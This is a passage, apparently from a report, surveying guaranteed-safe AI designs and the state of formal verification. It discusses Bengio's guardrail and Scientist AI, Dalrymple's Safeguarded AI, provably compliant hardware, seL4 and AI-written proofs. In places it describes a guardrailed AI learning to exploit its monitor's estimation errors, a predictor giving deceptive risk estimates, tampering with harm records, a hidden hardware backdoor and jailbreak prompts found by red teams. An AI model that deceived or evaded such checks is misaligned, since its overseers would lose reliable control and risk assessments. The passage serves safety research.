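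If one of the hypotheses is false, davidad argued, this would become clear before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. The argument works for model checking, because a failure there would mean that no proof is produced. It is weaker for the world model and the list of harms, because if both omit some danger, the verifier can still produce a valid proof, and somebody would have to notice the omission. The AI tools that search for surprising or objectionable futures would help, but they are a form of red-teaming, and nobody could put a limit on how much they miss.

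A commenter on the draft pointed out that a search capable enough to find a policy satisfying the theorem may also find policies that satisfy it in unintended ways. Dalrymple's defence is to use a wide set of models, so that for every harmful trick a policy might rely on, at least one model should predict the harm and the proof would fail. Yet the set cannot be so wide that no useful policy passes. The commenter thought that if this balance was achievable, a toy example should be able to demonstrate it. Dalrymple agreed but had not yet produced one.

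In 2024, Dalrymple developed the plan into Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. He has since described the earlier draft as largely outdated, though he still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. The later design relies on a gatekeeper, so a proof can cover a single output instead of everything a policy might do. Such proofs should be easier to find, but the system has to find them while it is running. It also needs a safe fallback when it finds none, like the backup controller in the microgrid.

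### Provably compliant systems

Writing a specification for the whole world is the most daunting part of Dalrymple's plan. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts instead with specifications for software and hardware. It defines a provably compliant system as any combination of hardware, software and social institutions that provably meets a formal specification.

Their basic building block is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1998. This is a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only such programs, in three steps:

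1. The manufacturer builds a specification and a proof checker into the chip.
2. A developer, or the developer's AI, writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The chip checks the proof before it loads the program, and refuses to run the program if the check fails.

The developer's identity and intentions do not affect the result. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to machines that act in the physical world, such as drones, which would have to check that an action complies with the rules before taking it. Other rules would govern how those rules can be changed, for example by requiring a vote. Treaty parties would need a similar procedure to amend a technical standard that their hardware enforces.

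This design has no obvious place for today's frontier systems. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy formal verification. They expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, though they admit this is controversial. Developers would still train networks, but only to discover knowledge and algorithms. They would then convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, prove the code correct, and run it in place of the network.

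Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sorting as a test case. Researchers would train a network on pairs of unsorted and sorted lists until it could sort new ones. Another AI, with access to all the network's weights, would then have to work out which sorting algorithm the network had learned and write it as a program. If the algorithm was the insertion method described earlier, the proof by induction would apply, and the network would no longer be needed.

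They argue that this conversion need not make a system less capable. A neural network is easy to train because small changes to its weights cause gradual changes in its performance, so training can improve it step by step. Searching directly through all possible computer programs is much harder, because changing one symbol can break a program completely. But this advantage applies only to learning, because once someone has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it just as efficiently.

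The argument is persuasive for sorting, where the algorithm is short and everyone agrees on what a correct result is, but less so for a task such as translation. A network's skill at translating may consist of millions of weak regularities that do not reduce to a short program. Even if researchers extracted all of them, they would have no formal definition of a good translation to verify the code against. Tegmark and Omohundro cite evidence that language models reuse recognisable circuits and can sometimes be divided into modules, which gives some hope for extraction but does not supply the missing definition.

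They also considered having an AI explain its own knowledge as code, but worried that this might require human-level general intelligence, by which time it could be too late. This is one reason to give the job to a second AI that studies the first.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They support this claim with the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in all models of a formal system has a proof in that system. Every computer has a finite number of possible states. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

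The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it is short enough to write down, so a system can be safe even though nobody can prove it. For example, checking all 2^320 possible ten-item lists would in principle prove a sorting program correct for lists of that length, but no computer could finish the job.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the machine. A real chip may differ from its description, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that exploits this. The attacker hides a tiny capacitor in the chip that stores a little charge whenever the chip executes a certain rare instruction. After enough repetitions, the capacitor opens a backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro list hardware verification and proofs about physical tampering among the unsolved problems.

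The design's main attraction is that it can begin with modest specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with security, for example by proving that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof needs no model of human society. But a rule built into chips constrains only those chips, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard for powerful hardware. Anyone who could manufacture powerful chips outside that standard would escape the guarantee.

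### Scientist AI and the bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, would instead keep neural networks, let them learn the world model from data, and allow for the chance that they have learned the wrong one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how a guardrail could do this. Their guardrail examines each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm may be too high.

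Bengio and colleagues compare judging whether an action is safe to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. Each member estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the design uses the most pessimistic estimate from a member whose theory is still plausible. Averaging the estimates would be dangerous, because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. Using the most pessimistic estimate from the whole committee would be safe, but one member who always predicted disaster would block every action.

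Bayesian inference determines which theories are plausible. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, the system multiplies that probability by the probability the theory assigned to those data. It then rescales the results for all the theories so that they add up to one, which gives each theory's posterior probability.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it in the ranking. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

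Suppose the warehouse robot proposes an unfamiliar shortcut, and its owner accepts at most a 1% chance of a collision. The robot has four theories about how forklifts use the shortcut, each with a prior of 0.25. Let α be 0.02.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of a collision | Does the guardrail keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts almost never use the shortcut | 0.70 | 0.1% | Yes |
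| They use it occasionally | 0.20 | 0.2% | Yes |
| They use it at busy times, including now | 0.09 | 5% | Yes |
| They use it constantly | 0.01 | 10% | No, because 0.01 is less than 0.02 × 1 |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.66%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot proceed. The cautious guardrail uses the highest prediction among the theories it has kept, which is 5%, so it blocks the action.

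The guarantee depends on p, the prior probability of the true theory, and on δ, the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ × p, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action that the guardrail considers:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

In the example, p is 0.25. If the owner tolerates a δ of 0.1, then δ × p is 0.025, which is more than the α of 0.02. The owner can therefore be at least 90% confident that the guardrail will never underestimate a risk.

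The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, this number does not rise on average as data arrive. A positive number that does not rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × p. In that case, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, because α is smaller than δ × p and the combined posterior in the test is never more than one. The highest estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

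The guarantee holds even when the data change over time, including when they depend on the AI's own actions. Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for independent samples from an unchanging source. After enough such data, the guardrail can rely on a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The result gives no figure for how much data is enough, and they consider its assumption of independent samples unrealistic.

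### How useful is the bound?

The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates from the start. That may be reasonable for a slot machine, but for the whole world it would require a complete and correct theory of everything relevant. The paper lists this as an open problem, in the hope that future bounds can work with partial theories.

Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it can also make the guardrail too cautious. With a million equally probable theories and a δ of 0.1, α has to be below one in ten million. The guardrail then discards hardly any theories, so it can block a harmless action because one far-fetched theory predicts disaster.

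Bengio and colleagues saw this excessive caution in a small experiment. An AI chose among ten slot-machine levers for up to 25 turns and had to learn from the payouts which levers paid best. If a payout exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, which led to few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed similarly to a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so the proof guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the guarantee is compatible with useful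 behaviour, even in a very simple world.

A guardrail that knew the true theory also did badly when the researchers let it accept a 10% risk of an explosion on every turn. The limit applied to each action rather than the whole task, so the risks could add up to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 turns.

The paper addresses tampering with the system's records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of that data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If falsifying the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block an AI's first attempt to do so.

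Real systems could only approximate these calculations, probably with a neural network. An AI whose actions are blocked may then learn which actions are more dangerous than the network estimates, and exploit those errors as the planner tends to. Bengio and colleagues also list this as an open problem.

### Training a predictor that has no goals

A guardrail would be worse than useless if the network inside it had its own goals and gave deceptive risk estimates. Bengio's solution, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about the effects of its answers. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

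*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two features of current training. Networks learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for how their answers affect human judges. Scientist AI would avoid both features.

To prevent imitation, software would label the training data before the predictor is trained on it. An article's claim that a drug works would become the statement "this author claimed that the drug works", with its source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence would be labeled as facts. The predictor would then treat "the drug works" as one possible explanation for why the author made the claim, and estimate its probability. Someone who wants to know whether the drug works could ask for that probability instead of a prediction of what people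 would say about the drug.

To avoid rewarding the predictor for the outcomes its answers bring about, training would use only a fixed set of data and would never take into account what happened after the predictor gave an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of actions, including those of its own answers.

Separate code that people can audit would handle anything that requires action, such as using a search tool. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, this code would use the predictor to estimate how much that answer or action would raise the odds of specified harms, compared with doing nothing. If the estimated increase was above a threshold, the code would withhold the answer or block the action.

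The main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind this guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest dangerous fraction in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

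The paper argues that R is tiny because the harms it considers would require a predictor to underestimate the risk on many related questions in ways that fit together, and very few of the possible predictors would do so by accident. It argues that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof, and the theorem's conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers put into it. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

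The theorem also covers only one danger. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and larger systems that combine the predictor with AI agents. It measures safety by what the data imply, so it would miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The argument also depends on how the training data are labelled, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what the labelling must achieve and do not provide a finished method.

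Because this theorem is about a training process, it gives a rival party to a treaty no way to certify a finished predictor by examining it. The rival would need evidence that the developer had used neutral data, followed the prescribed method and not trained many predictors in order to pick a dangerous one. The paper acknowledges that someone could engineer the data or the prior so that even an honest predictor would steer people towards harm, and it leaves this problem for separate work. A government acting in bad faith would have a strong reason to engineer them this way.

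The predictor may be more useful as one of several safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests using it this way to supervise AI agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further checks.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had a theory of Scientist AI but no public system. *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic November article in the Canadian publication Be Giant, reports that the organisation started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is supposed to be a guardrail for AI systems such as Claude and Gemini.

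The resources for a serious attempt became available only recently. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and testing core components (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026).

LawZero's published research consists mainly of theory and of experiments on other developers' models. In one experiment, researchers disturbed the internal signals of open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could detect the disturbance and identify the sentence it affected, often with perfect accuracy. Because one kind of disturbance resembles a technique used in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise that it is being trained. The result is relevant to AI safety, but it doesn't show that a network trained the way Bengio proposes would make good predictions.

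### Starting with definitions

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has not committed to any one design. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They want to do for AI safety what Goldwasser and others did for cryptography.

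RESI aims to find precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that satisfy them, as cryptographers did for security. For centuries, people invented ciphers, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined precisely what it means for a cipher to be secure, then invented methods that provably meet the definition under stated assumptions. Many of those methods have withstood decades of attack.

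It also looks for impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can achieve a given goal under given assumptions. The earlier finding about hidden backdoors is one example. Such a result would keep treaty negotiators from relying on an inspection that cannot work and point researchers to assumptions they could change.

RESI also covers composition, meaning whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. All three designs need them to hold. A verified program, a verified chip and an honest predictor could each satisfy its own specification and still cause harm together if each specification relied on another component to prevent that harm.

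The comparison with cryptography has a limit. Cryptographers can define a cipher's security in terms of messages, keys and what an attacker can compute, without a model of the world. The same approach should work well for some properties of AI systems, such as whether one program can read another's data. But a definition of harm to people would have to refer to the world outside the computer, as Dalrymple's world model does. RESI had not yet chosen its research topics or working group leaders, so it is too early to judge what it can achieve.

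### The designs compared

| Design | What its authors would prove | What the proof is about | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | The listed harms stay within their limits, with at least a stated probability, in every model in the set | A whole policy or, in Safeguarded AI, each output | At least one model in the set is close to reality, and the list covers every serious harm |
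| Provably compliant systems | A program meets its specification, and the hardware runs only programs with valid proofs | Code and devices | The specification covers what matters, the description of the hardware is accurate, and nobody has powerful hardware outside the standard |
| Scientist AI, 2024 bound | With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates a risk | Each proposed action | The true theory is among the candidates, α is small enough, and the system calculates the probabilities correctly |
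| Scientist AI, 2026 theorem | Training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm through coordinated lies | A training process | Such predictors are rare, training does not favour them, and the data and prior are neutral |

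## How much can be formally verified today?

All of these designs depend on proofs about things as large as operating systems, chips and neural networks. Engineers have been proving properties of substantial pieces of conventional software since 2009, and in 2026 AI systems made such proofs far cheaper to produce. Proofs about neural networks are still narrow, and nobody has proved a broad safety property of a frontier system.

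### An operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can compromise everything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel that researchers in Sydney designed so that they could prove it correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain that the proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

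- An abstract specification defines what each operation must do, but not how.
- An executable specification, which comes from a working prototype, fixes the algorithms and data structures.
- The C code is the program that engineers compile and run.

One proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows, and another shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. Many security properties that hold for the short abstract specification therefore also hold for the C code. For example, the team proved that a program cannot change data without permission. That proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof about the C code.

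Proving confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn another program's secrets, took 40.7 person-months. If a specification leaves a choice open, the code could make that choice depend on a secret and so reveal it. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification and redo parts of the earlier proof.

Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 for general tools that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, reports in *Proof Statistics* that the first complete proof in 2009 covered 7,500 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. By 2014, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

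Before the C proof of the seL4 kernel began in earnest, users had found 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144, mostly slips such as typing errors and misread specifications. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is some of the best evidence that a proof makes a practical difference, because the same careful team wrote the verified and unverified parts.

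Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Small changes to the kernel can also require a lot of work on the proof. When the developers added one new kind of access permission, they changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the kernel's proofs, finished the first correctness proof for a version of the kernel that runs critical and less critical tasks side by side, as a car's computer must. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The version that shares one kernel among several processor cores remains unverified.

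### Verified vehicles under attack

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the American defence research agency DARPA tested whether such software could withstand skilled attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

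DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the whole system:

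- It is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in remotely.

The next test is more relevant to AI. The researchers used seL4 to split the vehicle's mission computer into two isolated partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera application. This time DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a quadcopter flight, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed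 no difference in handling.

A guaranteed-safe design could run a neural network in place of the camera application. A gatekeeper is useless if the AI can get around it, and a verified kernel can block every software route except the one through the gatekeeper. The kernel's proof does not depend on what the network does.

HACMS excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Treaty inspectors could do neither, because the host of an inspected system would own the hardware and have unlimited physical access to it.

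### Neural networks

A proof about a neural network usually covers only a small region of its possible inputs. A typical proof for an image classifier shows that the network will still recognise a stop sign if every pixel in one particular photograph changes by at most 1%. This covers a vast number of altered images, but not a different photograph of the same sign.

A tiny network shows why such proofs are difficult. It takes a number x between −1 and 1, passes it to two hidden units, and adds their outputs. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

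The quick method is to find a limit for each unit separately. Neither unit can output more than 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the claim. This limit is too high because the two units are never active at the same time. The verifier can find a lower limit by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the sum is x, and if x is negative, the sum is −x. In both cases the sum is at most 1, so the claim is true.

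Most networks in this field use units called ReLUs, which are either active or inactive. A network with n of them has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units to consider. For 300 units, that is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

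Researchers have verified networks of 300 units each that advised aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One proof established that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network will advise a sharp right turn. Such proofs were possible because many combinations of active and inactive units can never occur for the inputs being checked. Newer tools first calculate limits on every unit's value, then split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

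The number of undecided units therefore matters more than the total size of the network. If an image changes only slightly, almost every unit keeps its state, which is how the annual competition for these tools could include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. If larger changes are allowed, the same tools can fail on even a much smaller network. Records for network size are hard to interpret without knowing how large a region each proof covers.

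Frontier systems are harder to verify for reasons besides their size. They multiply internal signals together, which makes tight limits on their outputs harder to calculate than for simple ReLU networks. A useful safety property would also have to cover nearly all possible prompts, rather than a small region around one example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments.

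### Certificates that a network can learn

For a network that controls a machine, engineers can sometimes avoid analysing long sequences of actions. They look for a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state of the machine a number. The number is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

If V also meets some technical conditions, the machine must settle at its target. Suppose a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target every second, and let V be x². After one second, V is (x/2)², a quarter of what it was, so the condition holds wherever the drone starts. Checking a single step from any starting point is therefore enough to prove a claim about the drone's entire future. The microgrid's barrier certificate worked similarly, but it showed that the grid would never enter an unsafe state, while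 a Lyapunov function shows that a system will reach a desired one.

Nobody could write V by hand for a complicated machine with a neural controller, so engineers can train a second network to serve as V and correct it using a verifier's counterexamples, as in the learned version of the microgrid's barrier certificate. Ammann sees certificates like this as a promising alternative where a conventional proof may not be feasible, such as a proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable.

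The verifier still has to check the condition for every state in the region where the machine operates. If it divides the range of each variable into ten intervals, it has to check a million combinations for a machine with 6 variables and a trillion for one with 12. Published examples have mostly been pendulums, simple vehicles and drones. The method also needs equations for how the machine moves, so there is no obvious way to apply it to an AI system that writes emails or computer programs.

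### AI systems that write proofs

Until recently, the supply of experts limited how much conventional software anyone could verify. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods specialists worldwide. Language models are now removing this limit.

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports an early measurement of how well AI systems can write formally verified programs. Tegmark's team gave the systems formal specifications and asked them to write both a program and a proof that it met the specification, a task he calls vericoding. The success rates in the languages Dafny, Rust and Lean were 82%, 44% and 27%. Part of the difference comes from the tools, since Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver while Lean usually needs more of the proof spelled out. On the easier task of proving that an existing program met its specification, success had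 risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Those exercises were small compared with the work published in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of randomly varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement about all possible inputs and proved it.

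EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points into the libraries, the program finishes normally on any input below 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Claude has written 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the same work, says Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that programs use to read structured documents.

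Most of these proofs establish less than the one for seL4, which covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But stronger results are following. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. That proof has more than three million lines.

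Other teams are working on x86, the instruction set that most servers use, which is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof to cover an x86 Linux program of a common type from start to finish (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Like Anthropic's, their proof concerns the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. That would matter to an inspecting state, because a compiler is a good place to hide a backdoor.

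### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that long formal proofs have become much easier to produce. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had done this in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

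Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved the result again in 28.7 hours. They generated a third as much text as the first team and produced a proof one-seventh as long (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). But they had a head start, because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, including the main milestones, and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

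Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to formalise the whole classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier project that took six years to formalise one important part of that proof.

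The agents' work exposed many small errors in the published articles and 34 more notable problems. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty argument by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had relied on this proof for decades, so treaty parties have reason to insist on machine checking even when respected specialists on both sides accept an argument.

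| Subject | Size of the original | Length of the formal proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first complete proof (2009) | 7,500 lines of verified C | 200,000 lines | People, about 20 person-years including tools |
| Open-source libraries (2026) | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million lines | Claude, with Anthropic and Theorem |
| Signal's core cryptography (2026) | Checked down to machine instructions | Over 3 million lines | Google DeepMind's agents |
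| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | 129 pages | 13 million lines | Dozens of agents, 11 days |
| Finite simple groups (2026) | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines | Dozens of agents and Axiom's staff, 24 days |

Nobody needs to read most of these proofs, and nobody will, but people do need to read the statement each one proves. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Lean's standard mathematical library, rather than a subtly different and easier claim.

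Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, told Anthropic the result was an extraordinary achievement. But he said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why.

### Why nobody has a proof about a frontier system

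These successes may not extend to frontier AI systems, because in each case the agents had existing reasoning to follow. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem followed a known argument, and the programmers who wrote the software libraries had some idea of why the code should work. Nobody has an argument for why a frontier system is safe that an agent could translate into Lean. This is a weaker reason for doubt than it was a year ago, because AI systems now also produce new mathematics, for example in recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

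The lack of a statement to prove is a bigger obstacle. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and "does not crash" is nearly as easy to define. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and building models. Doing this for an AI system's effects on people may be very hard.

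Even a perfectly defined safety claim might be false. Suppose a government wants proof that a model will never explain how to make a certain weapon, whatever the prompt. If even one prompt gets the model to explain this, no AI, however capable, can prove the claim. Red teams have repeatedly found such prompts for released models. A weaker claim, such as that at most one prompt in a million succeeds, might be true, but it would not reassure anyone who expects attackers to search for the prompts that work.

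Even if the claim is true, its shortest proof may be impractically long. Proofs about conventional software can be short relative to the number of inputs because programmers divide code into parts with separate jobs, and a proof can deal with each part once. Training does not organise a network in this way. Future AI systems might find enough hidden structure in a network to make a proof manageable, which is roughly what Tegmark hopes for when he proposes extracting a network's knowledge as code. Nobody has yet done this for anything like a frontier system.

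### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has such a property. People sometimes argue that this theorem makes guaranteed-safe AI impossible.

The reasoning is short. Suppose somebody had a procedure, D, that could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "launch". Take any program P, and write a new program Q that does two things:

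1. It runs P and hides everything P prints.
2. If P finishes, it prints "launch".

Q prints "launch" if and only if P eventually finishes, so applying D to Q would reveal whether P finishes. Since P could be any program, D would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so D cannot exist.

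The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about one program, as the seL4 team did, or to build a verifier that sometimes returns "not proved". A treaty could use such a verifier by certifying only systems with a proof. This would exclude some safe systems, but developers would be responsible for building one that passes.

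A developer can often make it easy to prove something about a system that contains an AI nobody understands. For example, the developer could send all the AI's output through a small filter that deletes the word "launch". Proving that the combined system never prints the word requires only verifying the filter and showing that the AI has no other way to print anything. The seL4 microkernel provides this kind of isolation. Blocking one word is trivial, though, and the AI could convey the same order in other words.

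Fisher and colleagues drew a similar lesson from HACMS and other projects. They advise engineers to develop a program and its proof together, because code written without a proof in mind is much harder to verify. The seL4 team made 54 changes to its C code just to simplify the proof. Anthropic's results have weakened this advice for simple properties, since nobody had designed those 123 libraries for verification, but the advice still applies to neural networks.

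Neural networks are hard to verify because of the amount of computation required, not because of Rice's theorem. A network calculates its next output in a fixed number of steps, so one could in principle settle any question about that output by trying every permitted input. Developers may be able to reduce the computation needed. Some researchers already train small networks so that the verifier's quick limits are tight and few units remain undecided, though this usually makes the networks less accurate. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier system.

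## Can the world and the idea of harm be written down well enough?

A proof about what an AI system will do in the world relies on a world model and a specification. If either is wrong, no amount of computing power will make the conclusion reliable. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world accurately enough, or define harm precisely enough, to deal with the most serious dangers.

Andrew Dickson set out this objection in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Steve Omohundro debated it with Dickson and others online. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered the objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

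### From Mars landers to viruses

Dickson starts with what formal verification achieves today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Their proof did not cover the descent or the chance that a transistor might break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

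Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and use formal methods to develop them, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson takes its absence as evidence that it is infeasible.

He argues that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could deduce what will happen. In 2022, a leading simulation of an unusually simple living cell covered 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating all of them for a year would take roughly a billion billion times as much computation, even if they were equally simple.

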